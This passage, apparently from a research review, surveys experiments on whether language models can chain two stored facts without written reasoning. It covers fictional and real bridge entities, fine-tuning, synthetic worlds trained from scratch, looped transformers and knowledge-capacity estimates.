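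The team also put other text between the two facts. Details about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other chains reduced accuracy to about 5%, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, though the loss remained better than chance.

In the online discussion of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a commenter objected that a model could score this well by naming any city from the right document. One of the authors agreed that they should have compared the results with that baseline. The commenter also reran the version with three other chains, and one run reached about 25%. Results evidently vary a lot between training runs, so the 5% average is rough.

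### One fictional fact and one real fact

Models do much better when the bridge is a real entity they know from pretraining. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, linked 20 fictional people to 20 large, well-known cities. In one version, OLMo-7B learned that a person lives in Tokyo and had to say what language people speak in that person's city. In the other, it learned that a person is the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

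The score is the correct answer's rank among the 20 possible ones, counting from zero, so a perfect model scores 0 and guessing averages 9.5. OLMo scored 0.00 when the fictional fact was the first hop and 1.80 when it was the second. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed similar but weaker effects. Models can therefore use a new fact about a famous city as either hop, but they do better when it is the first.

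Balesni, Korbak and Evans extended the first version to other kinds of bridge entity. They built 17 sets of about 20 facts each, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and asked questions such as who created that person's favourite language. Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the fictional facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions.

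That implies a composability of about 31% (20 divided by 65), but the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The test allowed only answers that occur in the set, so with about 20 people, a guess would be right at least 5% of the time. Some names may also make the answer easier to guess. In one of the paper's examples, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a surname doesn't help in guessing someone's favourite programming language, so such hints can't explain the whole result.

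### Whether popular bridges work better

Accuracy varied substantially with the type of bridge and the type of answer. Popularity could explain some of this variation, but Balesni, Korbak and Evans report no measure of popularity. The variation is also hard to interpret. On 20 questions, a model with a true success rate of 20% will typically score from 5% to 35%. Types also differ in how well Llama knows the real second fact, which affects two-hop accuracy even if Llama combines the facts equally well across types.

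*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) is the closest test of popularity. Mehri and Schütze took relations that a model already knew, such as the continent of a place, and assigned a random animal to each possible answer, for example "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on statements such as "the emblem of Paris in a certain novel shows a crab", without mentioning continents, and asked about the emblem of Munich. To answer "crab", the model has to use what it knows about where Munich is, so the continent is an unstated bridge.

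Across 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the best predictor of success was how easily a simple linear classifier could read the original answer (here the continent) from the model's representation of the place before fine-tuning. The correlation ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the models, and from 0.85 to 0.91 when Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often the places' names appear in the Dolma corpus. How accurately the model recalled the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74.

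The popularity of the places explains very little of why linearly readable facts are easier to build on. But the places are the head entities here, and the study did not count mentions of the bridges or how often each place appears together with its continent. Merullo and colleagues found that such co-occurrence counts predict linear structure better than mentions of the subject alone. Fact frequency could therefore still matter by making some relations more linearly readable than others.

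### Attempts to force composition

Balesni, Korbak and Evans tried two ways of making Llama 3 8B combine fictional facts it learned in fine-tuning, one of which concerned the layers that store the facts. If the model stores Russ's marriage to Hay in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay after layer 10 has already run, too late to look up the birthplace.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because if facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should have been around 50%. The team still tested it by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, then only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, and then all layers on the two-hop examples. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also weakened recall of the single facts, so the result is somewhat confounded.

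Which layers store the new facts clearly matters when the bridge entity is real. Feng and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with some of OLMo's 32 layers frozen, so the model had to store the new facts in the others.

| Frozen layers | Fictional fact is the first hop | Fictional fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

(These are average ranks, so lower is better.)

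OLMo recalled the single facts perfectly in all three conditions. A model can therefore recall a fact perfectly on its own but store it in layers where it is unavailable for a particular hop. But for the fully fictional chains, storing the facts in suitable layers was not enough for two-hop recall.

The other attempt rewarded the model for finding the bridge. The team added a term to the training objective:

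total loss = usual loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss is low when the model's representation at layer 10, at the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse", predicts the name "Hay" or resembles the model's input representation of that name. The constant c sets how strongly this loss affects training. The bridge loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed high on new ones, and two-hop accuracy did not improve. The model had apparently memorised the training bridges without learning to find new ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether the second hop would work if the model reliably found the bridge.

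### An entity learned as an output

Balesni, Korbak and Evans suspect that a mismatch between outputs and inputs causes the failure. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to write "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to look up a fact after reading "Hay", and the two representations of Hay need not match.

Experiments on small models support this idea. Zhang and colleagues compared the representation of the bridge that the first hop produces with the one that forms early in the network when the model reads the bridge's name. In an ordinary transformer, their similarity was about 0, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When the top four layers reused the weights of the bottom four, so that the same weights processed both representations, the similarity rose to 0.81. Accuracy on two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own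 in training rose from near chance to between 84% and 97%.

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) got a similar result by changing only the training data. They added examples in which the model sees a bridge's name and has to repeat it. Small models then combined facts almost perfectly in the simplest task, though accuracy fell as the number of first-hop relations increased. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, two-hop reasoning is impossible without these repetition examples.

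This does not fully explain why Llama failed. Lin and colleagues argue that pretrained models already have something like these examples, because ordinary text teaches them to copy words. Llama can surely copy the word "Hay", so being able to copy a name is apparently not enough to make that name a usable bridge.

Lin and colleagues also raise a doubt about the successes, because fine-tuning on single facts may create a direct association between head and answer even if no text contains both. They fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts from TwoHopFact and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". When a model answered the full two-hop question correctly, it also gave the right city more probability on this shortened prompt. Some of the success with fictional people and real bridges could therefore come from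 direct associations instead of two successive lookups.

### Well-connected bridges or the effects of fine-tuning

It remains unclear why real bridges work and fictional ones fail. In the online discussion of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the authors suggest that a bridge may need to appear in many facts, both as subject and as object, or in other two-hop questions. Each fictional spouse appeared in only two facts. A commenter argued that there is no reason for a model to form a single concept of such an entity, because a concept is mainly useful for connecting many inferences.

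The commenter later tested this informally with a matching game. Each set contained six items, such as a country, a colour and an animal, which gives 30 possible directed links between items. After training on 12 of the 30 links, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model could match items along links it had not seen. Gemma 3 1B could not, but the commenter fine-tuned it with a different method that updates few weights.

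A fact's earlier use in longer chains may also matter. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that models trained from scratch need to see the second fact in composed questions, and *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* suggests that they have to learn each fact twice. Pretraining may already have provided this exposure for "Scala was created by Martin Odersky". But as another commenter pointed out, such exposure can't explain why a fictional first fact works immediately, even though it has never been part of a chain.

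If this explanation is right, frequency matters through the number of different facts and uses an entity has. Thirty rewordings of the same fact increase an entity's mentions but not its connections. A rare real person who appears in 30 documents will usually have several facts attached, so the fictional results may underestimate two-hop recall for rare real entities.

The rival explanation is that brief fine-tuning stores facts differently from pretraining, in which case the failure has little to do with low frequency. Several findings fit this:

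- Feng and colleagues found that at about three times their usual learning rate (the size of each training step), OLMo learned the single facts equally well but was much worse at combining them.
- *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two ways in which models retrieve fine-tuned facts, either while reading the entity's name or only at the end of the prompt. A first hop that finishes only at the end of the prompt probably leaves too few layers for the second.
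- Shi's fine-tuned edits also combined good recall with poor composition, even though the bridges were real.

The mixed experiments, however, show that models can use fine-tuned facts in a chain. The fully fictional experiment trained Llama at a learning rate 13 times higher than the mixed one, which might explain the contrast in results, given Feng and colleagues' result. But Balesni, Korbak and Evans report that in preliminary tests, differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing did not explain it, though they give no figures for these tests.

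More repetition alone is unlikely to help. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models pretrained on each invented person's biography 1,350 times could reproduce the biographies. But after fine-tuning on questions about half the people, they could answer almost no questions about the other half. Varying the biographies' wording helped, but that experiment tested single facts, and the fictional spouses already had 30 wordings each.

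Another experiment by Feng and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the fine-tuning objection. They assigned an animal to each of the 20 cities and invented two verbs, "dax" and "wug", so that if John Doe "dax" Tokyo, then he "wug" the tiger. They trained the model on both kinds of statement for 80 people, but no statement linked a city directly to its animal. They then taught it only the "dax" facts for 20 new people, and it inferred their animals much better than chance. This worked if the "dax" facts came before the "wug" statements in training or were mixed in with them, but much less well if the "dax" facts came afterwards.

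Both links in this chain were fictional and learned by fine-tuning. With 80 people and 20 cities, each link between a city and an animal appeared in about four people's statements, eight times each, or about 32 times in all. Each fact about a fictional spouse appeared in nearly as many wordings, 30, but the model did not compose those facts. The models and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that too little repetition was not the reason composition failed for the spouse facts.

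| First fact | Bridge | Second fact | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional | Fictional | Fictional, taught on its own | Chance |
| Fictional | Real | Real | Composes |
| Real | Real | Fictional, taught on its own | Composes, less reliably |
| Fictional | Real | Fictional, taught only through chains | Composes |
| Fictional | Real | Fictional, taught on its own | Not tested by either team |

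The untested combination would be an easy next experiment. If the model can combine two fictional facts about Tokyo after learning each separately, it probably failed with the fictional spouses because it had no well-developed representation of them. If it can't, a real bridge entity is not enough, and the failure comes from either fine-tuning or the lack of composed examples.

An experiment that properly separated the two explanations would vary the number of connections and the training method independently. Researchers could invent bridges with either two facts or 50, and teach them in either pretraining or fine-tuning. They would repeat the facts about the sparsely connected bridges more often, so that every bridge had the same number of mentions, and test only pairs of facts that the model had learned separately and equally well. If the number of connections matters, the model should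 do better on bridges with 50 facts under both kinds of training. If fine-tuning is the problem, two-hop recall should work even for bridges with two facts when the model learns them in pretraining.

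## Models trained from scratch with and without composed examples

Two-hop recall may have failed for the fictional spouses because no training text had used their facts in a longer chain, or because brief fine-tuning stored the facts badly. Researchers can rule out fine-tuning as the cause by training a small model from scratch on an invented world. They then know every example the model has seen and can choose which facts are exposed. An exposed fact appears both on its own and in at least one composed question (a two-hop question included in the training data with its answer), while an unexposed fact appears only on its own.

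### Composition that arrives late

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) designed the artificial world that most later studies borrow in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. It has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own meaningless token. Every entity has 20 relations chosen at random, and each relation leads to a random entity, which makes 40,000 facts. An entity's token gives no hint of its facts, so guessing, which is a problem in research on real facts, rarely works here. If the tokens had meanings, a single fact would read "*Imagine*, performer, Lennon" and a composed question "*Imagine*, performer, spouse, Ono". The model has to produce the last token from the ones before it.

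Wang and colleagues made 95% of the facts exposed and 5% unexposed. They trained an 8-layer transformer on all 40,000 single facts and on a random sample of the two-hop questions that the exposed facts can form. The main setting they varied was the ratio between the two kinds of training example:

φ = composed training questions ÷ exposed single facts

A typical value of φ is 7.2, which gives 273,600 questions for 38,000 facts. Every composed question uses one fact as its first hop and one as its second, so φ is also the average number of training questions in which an exposed fact serves as the second hop.

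At this ratio, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it got at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions right, although they combined exposed facts. It came close to perfect accuracy only after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers use the term grokking for improvement that comes long after a model has memorised its training data.

A higher ratio of composed to single facts (φ) shortened the delay before the model could answer new questions. At φ = 18, it could answer 96.7% of them before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping φ fixed made no real difference, so the delay depended on φ, not on the amount of data.

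The proposed explanation is that chaining facts takes less storage than memorising every answer. A model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 composed answers, or 313,600 items. A model that chains facts needs the 40,000 facts in its lower layers for the first hop, and a second copy in its upper layers of every fact that serves as a second hop, which makes at most 78,000 items. Training also applies weight decay, a steady pull towards smaller weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores fewer items. Raising φ increases the number of items to memorise, while chaining never needs more than two copies of a fact. Stronger weight decay made the improvement come earlier, as expected under this explanation.

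Under the same account, the model should fail to chain unexposed facts, because nothing in training encourages it to copy them into the upper layers. Accuracy on questions built from two unexposed facts stayed at zero for 2 million steps, even though the model had by then seen each fact about 3,300 times, once per pass through the training data. In this artificial world, repeating a single fact did not make up for a lack of compositional exposure. Larger models learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

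The failure is specific to chaining facts. In a companion experiment, the model had to compare the attributes of two entities, such as their ages, and it succeeded with unexposed facts too. It could look up both values in parallel in the same lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. A two-hop question requires two lookups in sequence, and the second has to happen in a higher layer.

### Which of the two facts needs exposure

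Wang and colleagues tested chains in which both facts were exposed and chains in which neither was. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) used the same 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts and added chains in which only the first or only the second fact was exposed.

| First fact | Second fact | New two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | Succeeds, well after the model has memorised its training data |
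| Unexposed | Exposed | Succeeds, but later still |
| Exposed | Unexposed | Fails |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | Fails |

Zhang and colleagues found the same split, with accuracy above 80% when only the first fact was unexposed. In the *Imagine* example, the model can use "Lennon performed *Imagine*" as the first hop even if that fact appeared in training only on its own. But it can use "Lennon's spouse is Ono" as the second hop only if that fact was the second hop in a training question.

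An exposed fact normally appears in training questions as both a first hop and a second hop, so Ye and colleagues also tested whether appearing in just one position was enough for the model to use the fact in both. For a set of exposed facts, they removed every training question that used one as the second hop, but kept the facts on their own and as first hops. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts as second hops, while its accuracy on other questions did not change. Training on a fact as a first hop evidently does not teach the model to use it as a second hop.

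The tolerance for unexposed first facts appeared when 80% of all facts were exposed but not when 50% or 30% were, although φ was the same in all three conditions. It also disappeared when the researchers left the exposed facts out of the single-fact training. Ye and colleagues suggest that exposed facts teach the model one standard internal representation for each entity, and that unexposed facts leading to the same entity gradually come to produce that representation too, if they are a small enough minority. They call the resulting success illusory because it is a side effect of this alignment. That seems too harsh, since the model does reach the right answer through the bridge entity, but its success does depend on how well other facts have established its representation of that entity.

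A model trained only on composed questions, without single facts, still learned to answer new composed questions built from exposed facts, though more slowly. When the researchers withheld some single facts but kept the composed questions that relied on them, the model could state the withheld facts when asked.

On three-hop questions, the model again handled an unexposed fact only when it came first. Ye and colleagues also trained a larger model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on the two-hop data. It too learned to handle unexposed first facts, but its accuracy on them fluctuated a lot.

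### Low exposure and zero exposure

The most direct evidence that the amount of exposure matters comes from a dose-response test. Ye and colleagues stopped at a checkpoint where the model was getting about half of one type of test question right. They grouped the test questions by how many training questions had used the same fact as a second hop, and found that accuracy rose with that number. Facts that the model had practised more often as second hops became usable earlier. (The paper's text and its figure disagree on whether the first facts in this test were exposed. The second facts were exposed either way.)

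These counts vary mostly by chance, because the researchers drew the training questions at random. So unlike in natural text, a fact that appears often is not also a famous one. Some confounding remains, because a fact about Lennon can be a second hop only after a fact that leads to Lennon. Facts about entities that many other facts lead to will therefore tend to have higher counts, and part of the effect could come from the model having had more practice with those bridge entities.

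In these experiments, low exposure to a fact delayed success, while ordinary models with zero exposure never succeeded during the training that was run. This difference is hard to see in a real language model because developers rarely repeat a text thousands of times, so training may end before a fact with low exposure becomes usable. The model then fails on that fact just as it would on one with no exposure. If a model fails to chain facts through an obscure singer, more training on the same text might fix the problem if exposure was low, but would not if there was none.

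### What the upper layers learn from single facts

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside their 8-layer model. In the question "*Imagine*, performer, spouse", the lower layers identify Lennon and store his representation at the position of "performer". The upper layers, from layer 6 on, then have to combine that representation with "spouse" to retrieve Ono. In the single fact "Lennon, spouse", Lennon's name is already in the input, so the lower layers can retrieve Ono and the upper layers only have to pass the answer to the output. Repeating the fact in this form, however often, doesn't train the upper layers to look it up.

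They first used a patching test to check that the first hop was sound. In a two-hop question, they replaced the model's representation of the bridge entity with one it had formed for the same entity while answering a single-hop question about a different fact. For example, they would replace the representation of Lennon as the performer of *Imagine* with that of Lennon as the father of Julian. If the model represents Lennon the same way in both contexts, the final answer should not change.

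Early in training, the swap usually made the model answer incorrectly. Swaps from exposed facts began to work around when the model learned to chain exposed facts. Swaps from unexposed facts began to work later, just as the model started to handle unexposed first hops. Accuracy dropped when the researchers replaced the representation with random noise, so the model was relying on it. This fits the idea that first hops succeed once every route to Lennon produces the same internal representation of him, but the only evidence for that link is that the two changes happened together.

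The linearity test was about the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final layer's representation from layer 5's with a single matrix:

h(final layer) ≈ W · h(layer 5)

A single matrix shared by all 200 relations worked almost perfectly for single facts. For two-hop questions, it worked much less well at layer 5 but improved over the layers above. Merullo and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each relation, which can carry out a lookup itself. Because the matrix here was shared, a good fit means that the upper layers do little more than convert a finished answer into output form.

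The researchers also blocked attention from the relation to the entity before it, three layers at a time. On single facts, blocking the lower layers badly damaged accuracy, while blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect. On two-hop questions, they blocked attention from the second relation to the position that holds the bridge. Blocking the lower layers then had almost no effect, while blocking layers 6 to 8 cut accuracy to nearly zero.

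The strongest evidence that the model lacked a usable copy of the unexposed facts in its upper layers comes from an experiment that supplied one. Zhang and colleagues converted each entity and relation in those facts into the model's own layer-5 representations and fed these directly into layer 6. They trained only the upper layers on them, alternating with ordinary training so that the model kept its other abilities. Accuracy improved substantially on chains with an unexposed second fact, even though the training included no new two-hop questions.

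In Ye and colleagues' model, the bridge was readable from the internal representations for 92% of exposed first facts while the model was still only memorising, before it could answer new two-hop questions. A readable bridge therefore does not show that the model can use it to answer such questions. The percentage of questions in which Patchscopes finds John Lennon may be a poor measure of how often a model uses him as the intermediate step.

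### Running the same layers twice

If the trouble is that the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, one solution is to have no separate upper layers. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers, f, two or more times:

h₁ = f(input), h₂ = f(h₁)

Both passes can use a fact stored once in f. The first pass can find Lennon, and the second can look up his spouse with the same weights the model uses to answer "Lennon, spouse" as a single fact. Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of their model let it use facts that had not appeared in composed training examples, although it learned to do this much more slowly than with facts that had.

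In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) used the same 40,000-fact world but varied the number of passes a model makes through a 4-layer block. With one pass, the model is an ordinary transformer, and it never combined two unexposed facts. With two passes it learned to do so in about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data), and with four passes in about 2,000. An ordinary 8-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, still failed because it could recover the bridge but not complete the second hop. Kohli and colleagues compare unexposed facts to long-tail knowledge, which appears in pretraining text but never in the answer to a reasoning question.

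Zhang and colleagues tested looped models on natural-language facts from Wikidata. Their GPT-style looped model scored 79% when only the second fact was unexposed and 66% when both were. A Llama-style model scored 74% and 62%. For any pair of relations, no single answer was correct for more than 20% of the questions, so guessing the most common answer can explain only a small part of these scores. The facts were not a typical sample, because the team built the set around the 100 people with the best mix of incoming and outgoing links. They did this because ordinary collections contain too few two-hop chains to train on. One widely used set of multi-hop questions has a φ of only about 0.5.

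Looping works less well when the unexposed facts concern entities that never appear in any composed question. In the 40,000-fact world, exposed and unexposed facts share the same 2,000 entities, so nearly every bridge entity appears in some composed training question. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, used two worlds that share only their relations, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. Training included composed questions about one world and none about the other. A plain looped model answered 71.1% of new questions about the exposed world but 8.3% of those about the unexposed one.

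After the first pass, the model assigned the correct bridge a probability of nearly 1 in both worlds. But its representation of the bridge pointed in a different direction from the one it uses when the entity's name appears in the input. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.33 in the exposed world and 0.27 in the unexposed one (1 would be a perfect match). When Fu and colleagues blended the two representations in roughly equal parts between the passes, without further training, accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both worlds.

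This is good evidence for the mismatch between outputs and inputs that Balesni, Korbak and Evans suspected. The looped model had found the right entity and had the second fact available, but it could not reliably use the entity in the form in which the first hop delivered it. An architecture with the blending built in reached about 95% on the unexposed world when the facts were simple English sentences. (Separate entities may not be the only reason for the plain loop's poor score. Fu and colleagues trained on 10,000 composed questions, which makes φ only 2, compared with 7.2 in Kohli and colleagues' experiment.)

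### Practice in the right position

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, October 2026) complicates the claim that a second fact must appear in a composed question. Venuto and Venuto confirmed that a GPT-2-style model fails on chains of unexposed facts under the usual training, then changed only how the training data presented single facts. They kept the normal form, "Lennon, spouse, Ono", and added a version with a meaningless placeholder in front. The placeholder moves "spouse" to the third position, the position of the second relation in a two-hop question, and puts Lennon where the model would otherwise hold the bridge.

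With this addition, the model learned to chain unexposed facts, which appeared in no composed examples, and eventually reached 100% accuracy without a loop. The main experiment used a small, dense world of 200 entities and 20 relations, with a φ of 12.6. In the full-size world of 2,000 entities, accuracy on unexposed chains also improved but had not reached 100% when training ended.

Leaving out parts of the new data showed what the effect depends on:

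- When only the unexposed facts appeared with the placeholder, the model still failed to chain them. The exposed facts had to appear in that form too.
- When only some of the unexposed facts appeared with the placeholder, the small-world model succeeded on part of the questions and the full-size model failed.
- When training contained no composed questions at all, the model could not chain even the exposed facts.

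The model needs some composed questions to learn chaining, but it can then chain a fact that never appeared in one if it was trained on that fact in a suitable form. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links such facts to those that did appear in composed questions, which the model can already chain. They did not examine the model's layers to confirm this. On Zhang and colleagues' account, the lower layers could answer the placeholder examples alone, as they do ordinary single facts, so it is not obvious why the upper layers should benefit.

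The practical lesson is also unclear. In the synthetic data, a single fact always occupies the same positions unless someone adds a placeholder. In ordinary text, "Lennon's wife" can appear anywhere in a sentence, so positions already vary widely. Either that variety makes real models better at two-hop recall than the toy models, or position matters less when facts appear in sentences.

### Biographies of 100,000 invented people

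Karmim and colleagues ran the experiment with sentences instead of bare symbols. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, and gave each person one friend and one enemy. They split these people into two populations of 50,000. Everyone had biographies in five wordings, with the facts in varying order, but only the exposed population also appeared in composed text during pretraining.

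The composed text included implicit sentences, which omit the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"), and explicit sentences, which include it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). The researchers also wrote both kinds as structured triples, which list an entity, a relation and a value. Nine conditions combined these formats in different ways. The researchers pretrained a small GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned it on questions about three-quarters of the exposed population, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed population.

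| Text added for the exposed population | Exposed: two-hop | Unexposed: single facts | Unexposed: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Explicit sentences | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Implicit sentences | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Explicit triples | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| Implicit triples | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Both kinds of triple | 69% | 48% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 79% | 1% |
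| Both kinds of sentence and triple | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| All of the above | 71% | 80% | 1% |

Two-hop accuracy for unexposed people never rose above 2%. Poor knowledge of the single facts cannot explain this, because when Karmim and colleagues counted only the questions for which the model got both single facts right, it still answered none of the two-hop questions about unexposed people correctly. A lack of repetition cannot explain it either, because a baseline model with no added text went through the biographies about 650 times, in five wordings each, and scored 1%. A Llama-style model of the same size gave similar results.

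Explicit sentences had no effect by themselves. A text that names Marcus, Delia and Ashford presents the whole chain, but the model can predict "Ashford" from Delia's name without working out who the friend is. If the same holds for natural text, the useful passages would be those that leave out the bridge, and counting every passage that mentions all three entities would overstate the exposure that helps.

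The 76% for exposed people probably doesn't measure composition alone. Karmim and colleagues kept the test people's questions out of fine-tuning, but they do not describe keeping the corresponding two-hop facts out of pretraining. Each person has only 16 such facts, and the implicit sentences added about 1,400 tokens of text per exposed person, easily enough to state all 16 in several wordings. The model may simply have memorized a pretraining sentence saying that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford.

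Two other results also suggest that the model was not chaining facts. In the best condition, it named a person's friend or enemy correctly only 60% of the time, yet it answered two-hop questions correctly 76% of the time, which is hard to explain by chaining through those people. (The paper also reports an average of 99% for single facts in this condition, which is inconsistent with the 60%.) And when the model knew both facts, it answered 60% of the questions correctly, but a model that chains facts should do better on those questions than on the rest.

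Karmim and colleagues suspect that the composed text taught the model associations about particular people instead of a general ability to chain facts. If so, the difference in results between the two populations partly reflects whether the model had read their two-hop facts. The experiment still shows that tens of thousands of composed examples can fail to teach a transferable skill. But the symbolic experiments by Wang, Ye and Zhang and their colleagues are stronger evidence that exposure makes a particular fact usable, because they tested two-hop questions whose answers had never appeared in training.

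Model size made no difference in the range tested. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters recalled 93% to 94% of the single facts about unexposed people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions correctly. Their pretraining data contained no composed text, and two-hop questions appeared only in fine-tuning. Increasing model size therefore did not overcome a complete lack of exposure. The test did not measure whether larger models need less exposure or benefit more from it, and 774 million parameters is small by current standards.

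Karmim and colleagues also did not test questions in which only the first fact is unexposed, the case in which Ye and colleagues found success. Friends and enemies always belong to the same population, so a two-hop question about an unexposed person uses two unexposed facts. Judging by the symbolic results, a model might well answer a question about an unexposed person whose friend is exposed. The finding that models never compose facts about unexposed people may hold only when those people's friends and enemies are also unexposed.

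### How closely natural text resembles these worlds

Even an obscure real person is usually connected to well-known places or institutions. A little-known musician may have been born in Liverpool and attended a well-known university, and many texts use facts about Liverpool in longer chains of facts. If the symbolic results carry over, a model should be able to infer the musician's country of birth from Liverpool. It should have more trouble getting from one of the musician's songs to the musician's spouse, because hardly any text will have used the marriage as the second link in a chain.

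It is uncertain whether the results carry over to large language models trained on natural text. Ye and colleagues assume that composed chains outnumber isolated facts in real training data and that only a minority of entities are poorly connected, but they count neither. They describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large language models. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether natural text could replace composed examples. They tested only two linking relations and, for most formats, a single mix of 30% biographies and 70% composed text.

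Feng and colleagues taught OLMo-7B facts about fictional mayors. The model could use these facts as second hops, although no training question had used them in a chain. This result conflicts with the strict rule that a second fact needs prior exposure in a chain.

A possible explanation, suggested by the layer-freezing results, is that fine-tuning stored the facts in the later layers, where the second hop needs them. If so, the second fact has to be available in those layers in both the toy models and OLMo. Ordinary single-fact training never put it there in the toy models, but sometimes does in a large pretrained model. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens for facts that are rare in the pretraining text.

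## Model size when the training data is held fixed

Larger models in a released family tend to compose facts better, as Khandelwal and Pavlick found in OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Size may not be the cause, because developers often train their larger and newer models on more text or a different mix of data. Extra text repeats single facts more often and contains more passages that use a fact as one link in a chain, and either could improve two-hop recall in a model of any size.

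Yang and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models within families such as Mistral and Qwen 2.5, and found that size helped far more when the models wrote out their reasoning than when they didn't. They concluded that adding parameters alone does little for latent composition, but their comparison has the same weakness.

The Pythia models come closer to a fair test of model size. According to *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), every Pythia model was trained on the same data, about 300 billion tokens, in the same number of steps, whereas even the 1B OLMo 2 model was trained on 4 trillion tokens. But models of different sizes can be at different stages of learning after training on the same data, and the 6.9B Pythia model still looked undertrained at the end. Researchers have more control when they train small models from scratch on invented facts, because they can fix the data and train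 each model until it stops improving.

### How many bits a model can store

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), David Johnston, Sergio Sanz and Nora Belrose measured how much two-hop data a transformer can learn, in bits. If the answer to a question could be any of 1,024 equally likely people, it carries 10 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the person. A model that is certain of the right answer has learned all 10 bits, and one that gives everyone the same probability has learned none. A model that gives the right person a probability of one-quarter is still missing 2 bits, so it has learned 8. Added up over a whole dataset:

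information content = entropy of the dataset − total loss on the answers

The entropy is the number of bits needed to specify every fact, and the loss is the number of bits the model is still missing.

The usual estimate of how much knowledge a model can store is about 2 bits per parameter. It comes from a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies. The figure held across different depths and widths when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Other methods give different figures, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

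Johnston, Sanz and Belrose invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 randomly chosen relations to other people (mother, boss and so on) and four properties, such as an employer. They trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on single-fact questions covering every fact and on ten times as many two-hop questions, such as "What was Bob's mother's boss?" A model could answer the two-hop questions in three ways, which need very different amounts of storage. The table gives rough storage figures for 1,000 people, excluding their names and the four properties.

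| Method | Bits needed | Parameters, at 2 bits each | New two-hop questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store each fact once and use the same store for both hops | 169,000 | 85,000 | Any that combine known facts |
| Store each fact twice, in earlier and later layers | 339,000 | 169,000 | Those whose facts both appeared in the same positions in training questions |
| Memorise every two-hop answer separately | 2.9 million | 1.4 million | None |

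An ordinary transformer needs chain of thought to use the most efficient method, because within a single forward pass it cannot return to earlier layers after finding Bob's mother.

### Evidence that facts need a second copy

The measurements fit this account. Without chain of thought, the models' information content was close to 2 bits per parameter when the researchers assumed that each fact was stored twice. The other two assumptions fit much worse. With chain of thought, the models learned more than they could have if they stored every fact twice, and their results approached the limit for storing each fact once.

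The models also failed where double storage predicts failure. The researchers removed particular people, relations or facts from one position in the two-hop training questions, but kept all the single facts in the training data. Without written reasoning, the models could answer new questions only if both facts had appeared in the right positions in other two-hop questions. This requirement is stricter than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the model eventually handled a first fact that had appeared only on its own. This may be because Johnston's models were much smaller and often near their storage capacity, but nobody has tested this.

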